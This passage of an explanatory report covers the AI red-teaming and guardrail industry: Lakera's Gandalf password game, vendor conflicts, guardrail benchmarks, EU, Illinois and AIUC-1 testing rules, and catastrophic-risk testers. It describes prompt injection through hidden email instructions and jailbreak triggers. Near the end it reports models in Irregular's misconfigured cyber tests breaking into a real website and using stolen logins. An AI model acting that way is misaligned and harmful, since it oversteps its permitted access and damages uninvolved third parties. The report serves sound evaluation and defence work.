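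One of the investors, the security company SentinelOne, sells to the same enterprises as Alice. A year earlier, it had announced plans to buy Prompt Security, which protects workers from risky AI applications, for a reported $250 million to $300 million (SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025)). If a client hired Alice to test a system protected by Prompt Security's software, Alice would be looking for faults in a product owned by one of its shareholders. There are no reports that this has affected a test, but the client would want to know about the stake.

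### How Lakera turned a game into a guardrail

Lakera got its attack data from Gandalf, a free online game in which players try to talk a model into revealing a secret password. Higher levels have stronger defences. Entering the right password moves a player up a level and shows that the attack worked, so Lakera learns which attacks succeed without needing a judge to read the replies.

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Lakera's staff, reports that more than a million people have played the company's game, Gandalf, since May 2023. Playing for fun, they have sent over 40 million prompts and password guesses and spent a combined total of more than 25 years on the game. Gray Swan paid 9.5 cents in prize money per attempt in its 2025 agent contest. At that rate, 40 million attempts would have cost $3.8 million.

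Pfister and colleagues split an attack into a payload, which is what the attacker wants done, and a trigger, which is the technique that gets the model to do it. In the password game Gandalf, the payload is harmless, but a trigger that extracts a password may also get an assistant to approve a refund. A filter that learns to recognise triggers can therefore be useful outside the game. The researchers concede that password extraction is a narrow basis for conclusions about other applications.

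Developers typically build this kind of filter by training a model on many messages labelled as attacks or as harmless. The filter scores each new message and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more messages from innocent customers.

In autumn 2024 Lakera ran a version of the game that randomly assigned players to different models and tasks, and varied the order of the defences. It published the resulting prompts, about 280,000 from 15,448 players. Pfister and colleagues then tested the last prompt from each session against three kinds of defence. Only 14.5% of these attacks were blocked by all three, and each defence blocked some that the others missed, so a combination worked better than any one of them. Between 2.9% and 6.4% of the players who reached the level combining all three defences beat it, depending on the task. Ending a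 session after three blocked messages would have stopped 75% of the attacks that got past every defence, but it would also have shut out legitimate users who set off three false alarms.

The work led to two products. According to SecurityWeek, they were originally called Lakera Red, which tests a system before launch, and Lakera Guard, which blocks attacks once it is running. In announcing the purchase, Check Point (2025) calls them AI Red Teaming and AI Agent Security, and says the platform is powered by more than 80 million "adversarial patterns" from Gandalf. That number probably overstates the variety of the data, because the earlier total of 40 million included password guesses, and players of the same level are bound to try many of the same things. Still, the prompts from the 2024 experiment are less than 1% of the 80 million, so a competitor can't download most of what Check Point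 bought.

### Security companies buy the testers

Check Point announced its purchase of Lakera on September 16, 2025. Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features* reports that Lakera had about 70 employees. In its 2025 results, Check Point puts the cost at about $190 million in net cash. Both figures could be right if the $300 million includes shares or later payments, but the difference is a reason to be cautious about reported prices in this market.

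The table lists other AI testing firms that security companies have bought. The prices for the first three come from Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, and a dash means no price is known.

| Buyer | Firm bought | Announced | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | August 2024 | About $500 million (estimate) |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | April 2025 | $650 million |
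| F5 | CalypsoAI | September 2025 | $180 million |
| Zscaler | SPLX | November 2025 | – |
| CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI and Dreadnode | November 2026 | $495 million for both |

Forrester, a research firm, also counts the purchases of Pangea, Aim Security, Prompt Security and Apex Security, for about $105 million to $350 million each. These four firms mainly monitor or control how companies use AI. Companies outside the security industry have made acquisitions too. Red Hat, a software company, bought Chatterbox Labs to add safety testing and guardrails to its AI products, and OpenAI bought Promptfoo.

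According to Forrester, the security companies bought the startups to get skilled staff and a quick way into the market, and above all to avoid being the only large supplier with nothing to offer on AI. Some of the startups already sold both testing and protection. Paladin Capital Group, which invested in CalypsoAI, describes CalypsoAI's product as both red-teaming and protecting AI systems. But the acquisitions probably strengthen the link between the two services, because a company that earns most of its money from protection can afford to sell tests cheaply, or give them away, if enough clients then buy the protection.

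### What the vendor gains from each finding

Suppose the travel company hires a vendor that also sells a guardrail, and the company's assistant has two serious flaws. Hidden instructions in an email can get the assistant to request a refund, and the refund tool never checks the booking number. The guardrail can block many of the emails. The missing check needs a few lines of code from the travel company's own engineers, and the vendor sells nothing that would replace that code.

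The vendor therefore gains most from looking for flaws like the one in the inbox. It also gains from overstating their severity, because a client is more likely to buy protection against a critical flaw than a minor one. It gains nothing extra from finding the missing check, even though that flaw may cost the client most, and the client may never know if the vendor overlooks it.

These incentives can exceed the price of the test. Suppose the test costs $30,000 and the guardrail costs $60,000 a year on a three-year contract. If an alarming report raises the chance of a sale from 30% to 50%, the report adds $36,000 to the vendor's expected revenue.

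After the sale, the vendor gains from a clean retest, since a long list of new flaws would suggest that the guardrail doesn't work. A vendor that exaggerates problems before the sale and plays them down afterwards can show the client a big improvement when little has changed. These incentives add to the pressure on any tester paid by the company it tests.

Alice's marketing shows how easily a finding can become a sales pitch. In July 2026 Alice published a white paper on five ways attackers break customer-service agents bought from other suppliers. In the summary, Alice promises to explain which attacks those suppliers miss and how its product WonderSuite "closes the gap". The five problems may all be real, and a white paper isn't a client's report, but Alice is unlikely to dwell there on problems that WonderSuite can't fix.

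A retest can also mislead even if the vendor's judgement is unbiased. Suppose the assistant has 40 flaws, and the first test, using the vendor's library of attacks, finds the 30 that the library can expose. The vendor then installs a guardrail built from the same library, and it deals with 27 of the 30. The retest finds three flaws, a 90% improvement. But if the guardrail does nothing about the ten flaws that the library can't expose, 13 remain, and the true improvement is 27 out of 40, or about 68%.

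### The case for buying both from one firm

Vendors can reasonably reply that the people who found an attack usually understand it best and can write a rule to block it the same day. A separate guardrail supplier would first have to reproduce the attack from a written report, while the assistant stayed exposed.

Many buyers also prefer a single supplier. Forrester tells security chiefs that AI protection will arrive in the platforms they already use, so they won't have to combine separate products themselves. A buyer with one supplier has only one contract to manage, and that supplier can't blame another firm's test or guardrail when something goes wrong. A small company without AI specialists may realistically have to choose between a combined product and no test at all.

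There is also some evidence that attack data improves guardrails. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems for filtering messages, including specialised guardrails and general models given the same task. Lakera Guard caught 95.6% of prompt injections and PIGuard, another dedicated detector, caught 92.1%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. The researchers had asked the general models to look for harmful messages, not specifically for injections, which may explain part of the gap. Gandalf collects attacks of roughly this kind, so Lakera's result fits the claim that finding attacks helps to stop them.

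This is a good argument for letting one firm do both testing and protection, but a weaker one for letting that firm judge whether its own guardrail has solved a particular client's problem.

### Published tests of guardrails

Nobody seems to have compared the private reports of vendors that sell guardrails with those of vendors that don't, so there is no direct evidence of how much the conflict of interest distorts them. The closest substitute is public tests of guardrails, which show how much a result can depend on who runs the test. That is the main worry about a vendor's retest.

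Lakera Guard has had more outside scrutiny than most guardrails. Besides Check Point's claims, there are two studies that cover it by researchers who don't sell guardrails, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) and one by Waibl and colleagues. A competitor also tested it in *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). In the table, a false alarm is a harmless message that the guardrail flags.

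| Who tested Lakera Guard | What it had to catch | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its new owner, 2025 | Not stated | Over 98% | Under 0.5% |
| Independent researchers, 2025 | Disguised harmful requests | 78% | 10% |
| A competitor, 2026 | Attacks and harmful requests | 95.3% | 12.7% |
| Independent researchers, 2026 | Jailbreaks | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Independent researchers, 2026 | Prompt injections | 95.6% | 14.4% |

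(The 78% appears under a different heading in the summary table by Mariaccia and colleagues, but their breakdown by type of harm indicates that two headings are the wrong way round.)

The three most recent measurements found fairly similar shares of attacks caught, but their false-alarm rates vary enormously because the tests used different harmless messages. Waibl and colleagues made innocent requests look like jailbreaks and counted a false alarm whenever a guardrail flagged one. Few real customers write that way, so a company might be happy to block such messages, and the 81.9% false-alarm rate greatly overstates how often Lakera Guard would block ordinary customers. The competitor's harmless messages were also borderline cases. Check Point doesn't say what messages it used, so a buyer can't tell whether its figure of under 0.5% is any more realistic.

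Even Check Point's figures would mean many false alarms. If the travel company received 10,000 messages a day and ten were attacks, a guardrail that catches 98% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages would block nearly all ten attacks and about 50 harmless messages. About five in every six blocked messages would be harmless.

When competitors run the tests, the tester tends to win. Li and colleagues work for Beijing Caizhi Tech, the company behind DKnownAI Guard, which came first in their test both at catching attacks and at letting harmless messages through. It let through 150 of the 166 harmless messages, one more than Amazon's guardrail, and caught ten more of the 852 harmful messages than Lakera Guard did. The company's staff also decided which messages were harmful, and different labels on a few borderline cases could have changed the ranking.

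NeuralTrust ranks its own jailbreak detector 18 percentage points ahead of Amazon's guardrail and 59 points ahead of Microsoft's. In the test by Li and colleagues, Microsoft's product was only about 13 points behind the winner. Both results could be true, because each company chose its own test messages. Waibl and colleagues make a similar complaint about a public index whose publisher sells guardrails and has its own products at the top of most categories. Enkrypt AI also sells AI security software, and its *When Guardrails Bend* reports significant gaps in guardrails from Microsoft, Amazon and Meta after 2,160 attack attempts.

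Independent tests don't all agree either. In 2025 Mariaccia and colleagues tested five marketed guardrails and found that asking a leading general-purpose model whether a message was harmful worked better than any of them. Lakera Guard missed about a third of the undisguised harmful requests. Protect AI's LLM Guard missed almost all of them but did well on some disguised ones, which suggests that it had learned what jailbreaks look like rather than what makes a request harmful.

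The results of the 2026 study, which shares an author with the earlier one, are more mixed. The best specialised filters matched the best general models at spotting plainly harmful requests, and as a group they were about five times faster. General models did better on jailbreaks, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. The typical specialised filter flagged about half of the harmless messages that looked like jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the typical general model. The right guardrail therefore depends on the client's problem, and a vendor that sells only one isn't well placed to advise on the choice.

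Settings may also matter, since Waibl and colleagues ran Lakera Guard in its default configuration, as did the consultancy Wavestone in its *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*. That is a fair way to compare products, but it may understate how well a guardrail performs once clients adjust it, as they are supposed to. Lakera's engineers would presumably have tuned it better. That supports having Lakera install the guardrail, but it doesn't justify having Lakera evaluate it.

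In May 2026 Mindgard (2026), a red-teaming firm that grew out of research at Lancaster University, launched GuardBuster, a service that tests other firms' guardrails. Mindgard argues that vendors' accuracy figures prove little because standard test sets don't adapt as real attackers do. The evidence from Lakera Guard supports that caution, but Mindgard's bias is the opposite of a guardrail seller's, since it stands to sell more testing if guardrails look unreliable.

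### The rule for company auditors

Financial auditing had a similar problem. Before the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning slightly more from Enron for consulting and other services than for the audit. An auditor in that position risks losing a large consulting contract if it annoys the client. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. While a firm audits a listed company, Section 201 bars it from selling that company certain other services, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing and the design of financial information systems. The auditor may still sell other services, such as most tax advice, if the audit committee of the client's board approves them in advance.

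The closest parallel is the ban on auditors designing their clients' financial systems, which keeps them from having to judge their own work. An AI vendor judges its own work when it retests a system behind its own guardrail. But Enron's auditor had a reason to go easy on its client throughout, while a vendor that hopes to sell a guardrail has a reason to be too harsh at first and too lenient later.

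Because the Act applies to each client separately, an equivalent for AI would not require firms like Alice or Check Point to split up. Alice could test a new model for Anthropic and guard a bank's chatbot, as long as another firm tested the chatbot. Check Point could keep using Gandalf to improve its guardrail. The rule would preserve most of the benefit of shared attack data. Its main drawbacks would be a second contract and some delay while the client passed one firm's findings to the other.

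As with Promptfoo's ownership, whether that is worth it depends on who relies on the test. The law requires listed companies to have audits to protect investors, who can't inspect the books themselves. A corporate customer or insurer who is shown a clean retest is in a similar position, and may not know that the tester also supplied the guardrail. The travel company can check the findings itself, so it needs a ban much less.

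A buyer can get much of the same protection by contract. The contract can require the vendor to name, for every finding, the best fix that doesn't involve the vendor's product. The buyer can also hire a different firm to retest the assistant, both with the guardrail on and with it off. If the improper refunds come back when the guardrail is off, the missing check on the booking number still hasn't been added.

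## The EU code, Illinois's audit law and AIUC-1: rules that create demand for testing

Some companies now have less choice than the travel company, which can decide how much testing to buy, or buy none. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to test them by attacking them. Illinois will require large developers to have an outside audit every year from 2028. A private standard called AIUC-1 sets tests for AI agents whose makers want a certificate and insurance. These rules bring vendors new customers, but they differ in how much red teaming they require.

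| | EU AI Act and its Code | Illinois SB 315 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Developers of the most capable models | Developers of such models with revenue over $500 million | Nobody, but customers may ask for it |
| What outsiders examine | The model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards | Whether the developer obeys the law and its own safety policy | The agent and the company's controls |
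| How often | Before release and after major changes | Every year | Tests every three months, audit every year |
| Who does it | Qualified evaluators the developer picks | A competent firm the developer picks | AIUC tests, and an auditor it accredits checks the rest |
| What a bad result triggers | The developer must fix or hold back the model | Publication and a possible fine | No certificate |

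### What the EU requires of developers

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The act presumes a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, and the evaluation must include documented adversarial testing. The article doesn't require outside testers, so a developer could meet that duty with its own staff.

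The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, contains the rules on outside testers. The Code is voluntary, as CSET points out, but following it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may also show this by other means. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, but Article 55 of the act still applies to it.

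Developers that sign must assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Unless an exemption applies, both the developer's own team and qualified outside evaluators must test the model for each risk.

The Code says evaluators should get, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards and a view of its step-by-step reasoning. They also need enough computing power to repeat long tests, and engineering help to fix bugs that make the model look less capable than it is. The Code suggests at least 20 business days of testing for most risks. Testers must also be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers they are worried about. For example, a test of help with cyberattacks can't consist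 only of typing questions into a chat window if real criminals would give the model hacking tools.

Under the Code, an evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk being tested, experience of testing models, good information security and a willingness to protect trade secrets. Its examples of relevant expertise include a PhD or three years' work in the field. A firm that can only run a library of jailbreaks probably wouldn't qualify to test for biological weapons risk.

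### When a developer can do without outsiders

The first exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially increase the risk, and the developer must know of no other difference that would make it more dangerous. A new flagship model will rarely qualify, because developers build flagships to score higher, but a smaller, cheaper version of the same model often could.

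The reference model must have completed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. Outside evaluators may never have examined a model that qualifies by its release date. The developer must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, but the developer makes that judgement itself.

The second exemption applies if the developer searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. If testing then takes another 20, a developer with no evaluator under contract needs at least eight weeks before release, which is a good reason to sign long-term contracts with a few evaluators. The Code doesn't set a minimum fee for evaluators, so a developer could make an offer that few good firms would accept. If it found no evaluator,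 it would have to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model is safe enough to release.

A developer that uses either exemption must justify it in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can therefore see how often developers claim that no qualified evaluator was available. A developer that hires evaluators must explain in its report why it chose them and include any available reports from them, as far as confidentiality allows.

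### What happens after a bad result

If the risks are unacceptable, the developer must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve its safeguards and assess it again. But the developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk. It must explain whether and how the outside evaluators' findings affected its decision, but the evaluators have no veto. If they report that a model gives useful help with a cyberattack, one developer could cancel the release while another adds a filter.

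The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, examine a model, order a recall and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers make it risky for a developer to ignore alarming test results, even if it paid for the test and could have kept the results private.

The Code's other provisions create less paid work than they might seem to. The text published by the European Commission requires developers, after release, to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards. Developers must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can usually delay publication of the findings for no more than 30 business days. These terms are valuable to academics and nonprofits, but developers don't have to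 pay evaluators for their time. The Code's security measures also include frequent red teaming of the developer's networks and competitive bug bounties, both of which conventional security firms can sell.

### The EU's delayed rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act will also require "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit, to be accurate and resistant to attack. This could create demand for testing among ordinary businesses. The rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states have since backed new dates of December 2, 2027 for most of these uses and August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

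The delay removes a deadline that vendors could have used in their sales pitches. Even when the rules apply, the makers of most high-risk systems can do their own assessments, so many won't need an outside tester. The travel company's refund assistant probably isn't high-risk, but software it used to choose between job applicants would be.

### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind, after California's and New York's, and the first to require independent audits. It covers companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Few companies meet both conditions, so the law will lead to only a few audits a year.

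The audits under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are quite different from red teaming. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, which the act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework, but the act doesn't require the auditor to attack a model.

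The effect on vendors therefore depends on what developers promise. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. An auditor can check a promise that three outside teams will test every major release, but has much less to check if the developer writes that it hires outsiders when its staff see a need. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so it has a reason to keep its promises vague. It must also publish the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it may report that none did.

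The audit could still uncover problems that jailbreaking from outside would not, such as a developer releasing a model before its promised tests were complete. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the audit's methods. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

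The auditor must be competent, follow generally accepted auditing standards and have no financial interest in the developer. It must also have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of these models. A large accounting firm could meet this condition by hiring a few specialists as subcontractors, so some red-teaming vendors may work for the auditors rather than the developers.

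Only Illinois's attorney general can sue over a violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the act covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and an EU fine of 3% would be 15 times as large. A bad audit may harm a company more than the penalty would, through publicity or as evidence in a lawsuit over a later accident.

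### Approved evaluators without guaranteed customers

Other states have started with the supply of evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues compare laws on independent verification organisations, expert bodies that governments license to check whether AI systems meet set criteria. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets an organisation apply for this status by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but doesn't require any AI company to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 and likewise places no duty on the companies that buy audits.

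Connecticut's HB 5222 sets up a pilot verification programme with up to five approved organisations. Participation is voluntary, but companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. The travel company might pay for verification if it feared lawsuits from customers whose data its assistant had leaked. California's law gives companies no comparable benefit, so its approved evaluators will depend more on those that already want a test.

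Official approval could still help a vendor. CREST's accreditation sets a minimum standard for firms that sell security tests to businesses, and California's could do the same for firms that examine models. But state approval of testers is unlikely to persuade a company to buy a test it didn't already want.

Two federal proposals would create customers for testing vendors. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would have licensed organisations assess very large developers every six months. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, also provides for audits twice a year and would override some state laws. Illinois's law lets developers comply with an equivalent federal law instead, provided it includes independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

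Kalkar and colleagues object that most of these laws focus on developers of large models and on catastrophic risks. The travel company can't learn from an audit of a developer's safety framework whether its assistant will pay improper refunds. Kalkar and colleagues also want developers to be required to share information with people who evaluate deployed systems like this one.

### AIUC-1, a private standard with insurance attached

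AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents, aimed at products more like the travel company's assistant. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk", because an insurer tracks what goes wrong and can require precautions.

AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC runs the technical tests, while a separate auditor collects evidence about the company's policies and operations and writes the report. AIUC decides which firms may act as auditors. Schellman was the first, and BSI, the British standards body, now also offers the audits. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional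 accreditation, advertises that an agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts before it is certified.

That number is less impressive than it sounds, since Promptfoo's free edition allows 10,000 probes a month. The range of tests is a better reason to take the certificate seriously. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC tests the system in production for prompt injection, leaked data, false answers, harmful outputs and unsafe use of tools. An agent that pays out an improper refund should fail, even if it refuses to swear.

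CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* estimates that a company that already has good AI governance can get the AIUC-1 certificate in five to ten weeks. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* says the certificate lasts 12 months and requires technical tests at least every three months. These tests are more frequent than the Illinois audit or many of the one-off tests that businesses buy. But the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer who looks only at the certificate could miss a serious failure in a later test. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results as well.

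In August 2026 Lovable, whose agents write software from users' descriptions, became the first coding agent platform to be certified. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, reports that the certification comes with underwriting from Lloyd's, the London insurance market. In October AIUC also partnered with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two have launched a joint certification covering the business risks of AI systems and agents. The AICPA already governs SOC 2, the security report that many American software companies show to their customers. Its involvement partly answers Zeltser's earlier complaint that AIUC-1 had no authority behind it except AIUC's own.

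### How much an AIUC-1 certificate covers

Zeltser's more practical complaint is that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent. The company seeking certification decides which agent to submit, and with which tools and data. Suppose the travel company rents its assistant from a supplier that had an agent certified for answering questions, then turns on the refund tool. The certificate is still genuine, but it doesn't cover the function most likely to lose money. The travel company should ask which tools and model version the tests included.

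Some controls also require little or no testing. Zeltser warns that companies can meet some of the requirements on safety and harm to society with documents alone. CompliancePoint summarizes the society controls as requiring companies to "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and other catastrophic misuse. Two certified companies could therefore have done very different amounts of work in these areas.

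AIUC also has several interests in the result. It helps a company close gaps in its controls, then tests the company's agent, issues the certificate and sells insurance that the certificate makes possible. Its founders argue that the insurance keeps them honest, because AIUC would lose money if a certified agent caused large claims. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* disputes this, saying that AIUC earns a commission from an insurance carrier and doesn't bear the full risk. Mindgard sells red teaming, so it may compete with AIUC for testing budgets.

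Who pays the claims could make a large difference to AIUC's incentive to test carefully. Suppose an insurer charges $50,000 a year to cover a weak agent that will cause $80,000 in claims on average. AIUC would expect to lose $30,000 a year by certifying the agent if it paid the claims itself, but to make $7,500 if the carrier paid them and AIUC earned a 15% commission. A carrier that kept losing money would eventually raise its prices or stop working with AIUC, so AIUC would still have a reason to test carefully, but a weaker and less immediate one.

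### Whether compliance buys tests or paperwork

A common complaint about such rules is that companies buy whatever satisfies the auditor and learn little about their systems. New York City already has such a law. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

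For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer ignored the law or uses no such tool.

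Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Even a completed audit may change little. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no ratio that counts as a failure and doesn't require an employer with a bad result to stop using the tool. But publishing the ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, so an employer that expects a bad result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

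The Illinois law avoids the first of these problems, because computing power and revenue are much harder to dispute than the role of a hiring tool. It partly shares the second, since a developer can satisfy the auditor by carefully following a modest framework. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits of AI developers could turn into a "checkbox exercise". They propose four levels of assurance to show readers how deeply an auditor looked, but Illinois doesn't require any particular level.

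The EU Code, at least as written, is the least open to the complaint. A developer can't meet its requirements for outside evaluation with documents alone, because evaluators need the model, time and computing power. Its exemptions are its weak point because they depend on the developer's own judgement, as the New York law does. AIUC-1 falls somewhere in between, since it involves real attacks on the agent but lets the customer choose the scope.

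Some paperwork would help the next red team, such as a log of tests, a list of an agent's tools or the name of the person in charge of incidents. But a company wastes money if it buys the document instead of the test, and a rule that sets no minimum for testing makes this easy.

There is little good evidence from 2026 on what makes businesses pay for testing. Stan describes Lovable's certificate as aimed at corporate procurement departments, and Zeltser thinks the clearest reason to get certified is that customers ask for it. Both accounts are plausible, but neither is a survey of buyers. Brundage and colleagues also see procurement and insurance as ways to make audits more common, and recommend that governments require audits of the AI developers they buy from. Two of Brundage's co-authors work for AIUC, which would benefit from such rules.

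A company that gets certified mainly to satisfy customers will buy the cheapest certificate they accept. A travel company whose corporate clients ask only whether it is certified has no reason to pay for harder tests. If the clients asked to see the latest quarterly results and a list of the tools tested, it would have to care about the quality of the testing.

### The companies that voluntary testing missed

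Defenders of these laws can reply that even a weak legal duty reaches companies that a voluntary market doesn't. The developers that volunteer for outside evaluation are probably those with the least to hide or the most to gain from a reputation for safety. Article 55 also binds developers that refused to sign the Code, and the Illinois audit will cover large developers that have never allowed an outside evaluation. Even the 18 New York employers might well have published nothing without the law.

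This is a good argument for a legal duty, and it suggests that California's law is weak because it creates little demand for testing. If a state approves evaluators but doesn't require anyone to use them, it will mostly help developers that already wanted testing. But the argument applies only to companies the law covers, and computing thresholds exclude some models that badly need testing.

DeepSeek R1, for example, failed on all 50 of Cisco's requests, but its training very likely used fewer operations than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and far fewer than Illinois's 10²⁶. Its base model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion words and word fragments. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six, the usual rule of thumb, gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and further training added more. The Commission can designate a model below its threshold as a systemic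 risk, but R1 wouldn't have been presumed to be one. A business that downloaded R1 for a customer chatbot would have had to decide for itself whether to pay for a test.

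## Irregular and SecureBio: why few buyers pay for tests of catastrophic risk

A business that runs a chatbot has good reason to check whether it leaks customers' data, but much less reason to pay to learn whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon. A few specialists test for dangers on that scale, and their known clients are mostly AI developers and governments. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. SecureBio, a non-profit, tests how much models could help someone plan a biological attack.

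### Irregular's hacking tests

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular, an Israeli company, in 2023. In September 2025 it announced $80 million in funding, which its law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025), describes as the total of two rounds. Irregular (2025) said only that its annual revenue was in the "millions", far less than Alice reports. One reason may be that Irregular has few possible customers.

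Those customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, and Wilson Sonsini also lists Google DeepMind. CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* mentions government clients too. Sequoia Capital, an investor in Irregular, says in *Partnering with Irregular* that the UK government and Anthropic both use SOLVE, Irregular's method for scoring how hard a hacking task is.

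Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The largest part of the test, FrontierCyber, gives a model real software or hardware with no planted flaws and a goal that testers can verify, such as changing a protected message. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
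|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so Irregular's predictions are a poor guide to what a model will find difficult. The overall improvement is much more convincing. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a common browser. Irregular had turned off the browser's content sandbox, which normally contains such attacks, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to take over the browser. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't mention that the sandbox was off, which makes the model look slightly more dangerous than it does in Irregular's own account.

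OpenAI classed Astra as its first model with "Critical" hacking ability, the level at which its policy requires the strongest protections. Irregular's result supported that decision but probably didn't settle it. In a test that OpenAI's own staff supervised, Astra broke into an official release of a browser after 41 hours of work.

Tests like these can do harm. In July 2026 Irregular told OpenAI that a misconfigured test environment had let models reach the public internet. One test had a fictional target whose name matched a real web address. According to OpenAI (2026), a model broke into the real website, apparently through a basic security flaw, then found login details and used them. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents involving Irregular's environment. Fortune (2026) dates the earliest to April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed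 to contact hadn't noticed anything, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

Irregular paused the evaluations and added safeguards, and OpenAI said the partnership would continue. OpenAI may be satisfied with the safeguards, but it also has few other firms to hire.

### SecureBio's biology tests

SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no money for other assessments. It discloses in its public reports which arrangement applies, and payment never depends on the result. Because SecureBio is a non-profit, grants or donations presumably fund the unpaid work. Its AI team tripled its staff in 2025, according to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026).

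SecureBio's best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which both OpenAI and Anthropic use. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model must pick every true statement and no false ones. On a question with five statements, a random guess would be right about 3% of the time. SecureBio gave the test to 36 virology experts, who scored 22.1% on average.

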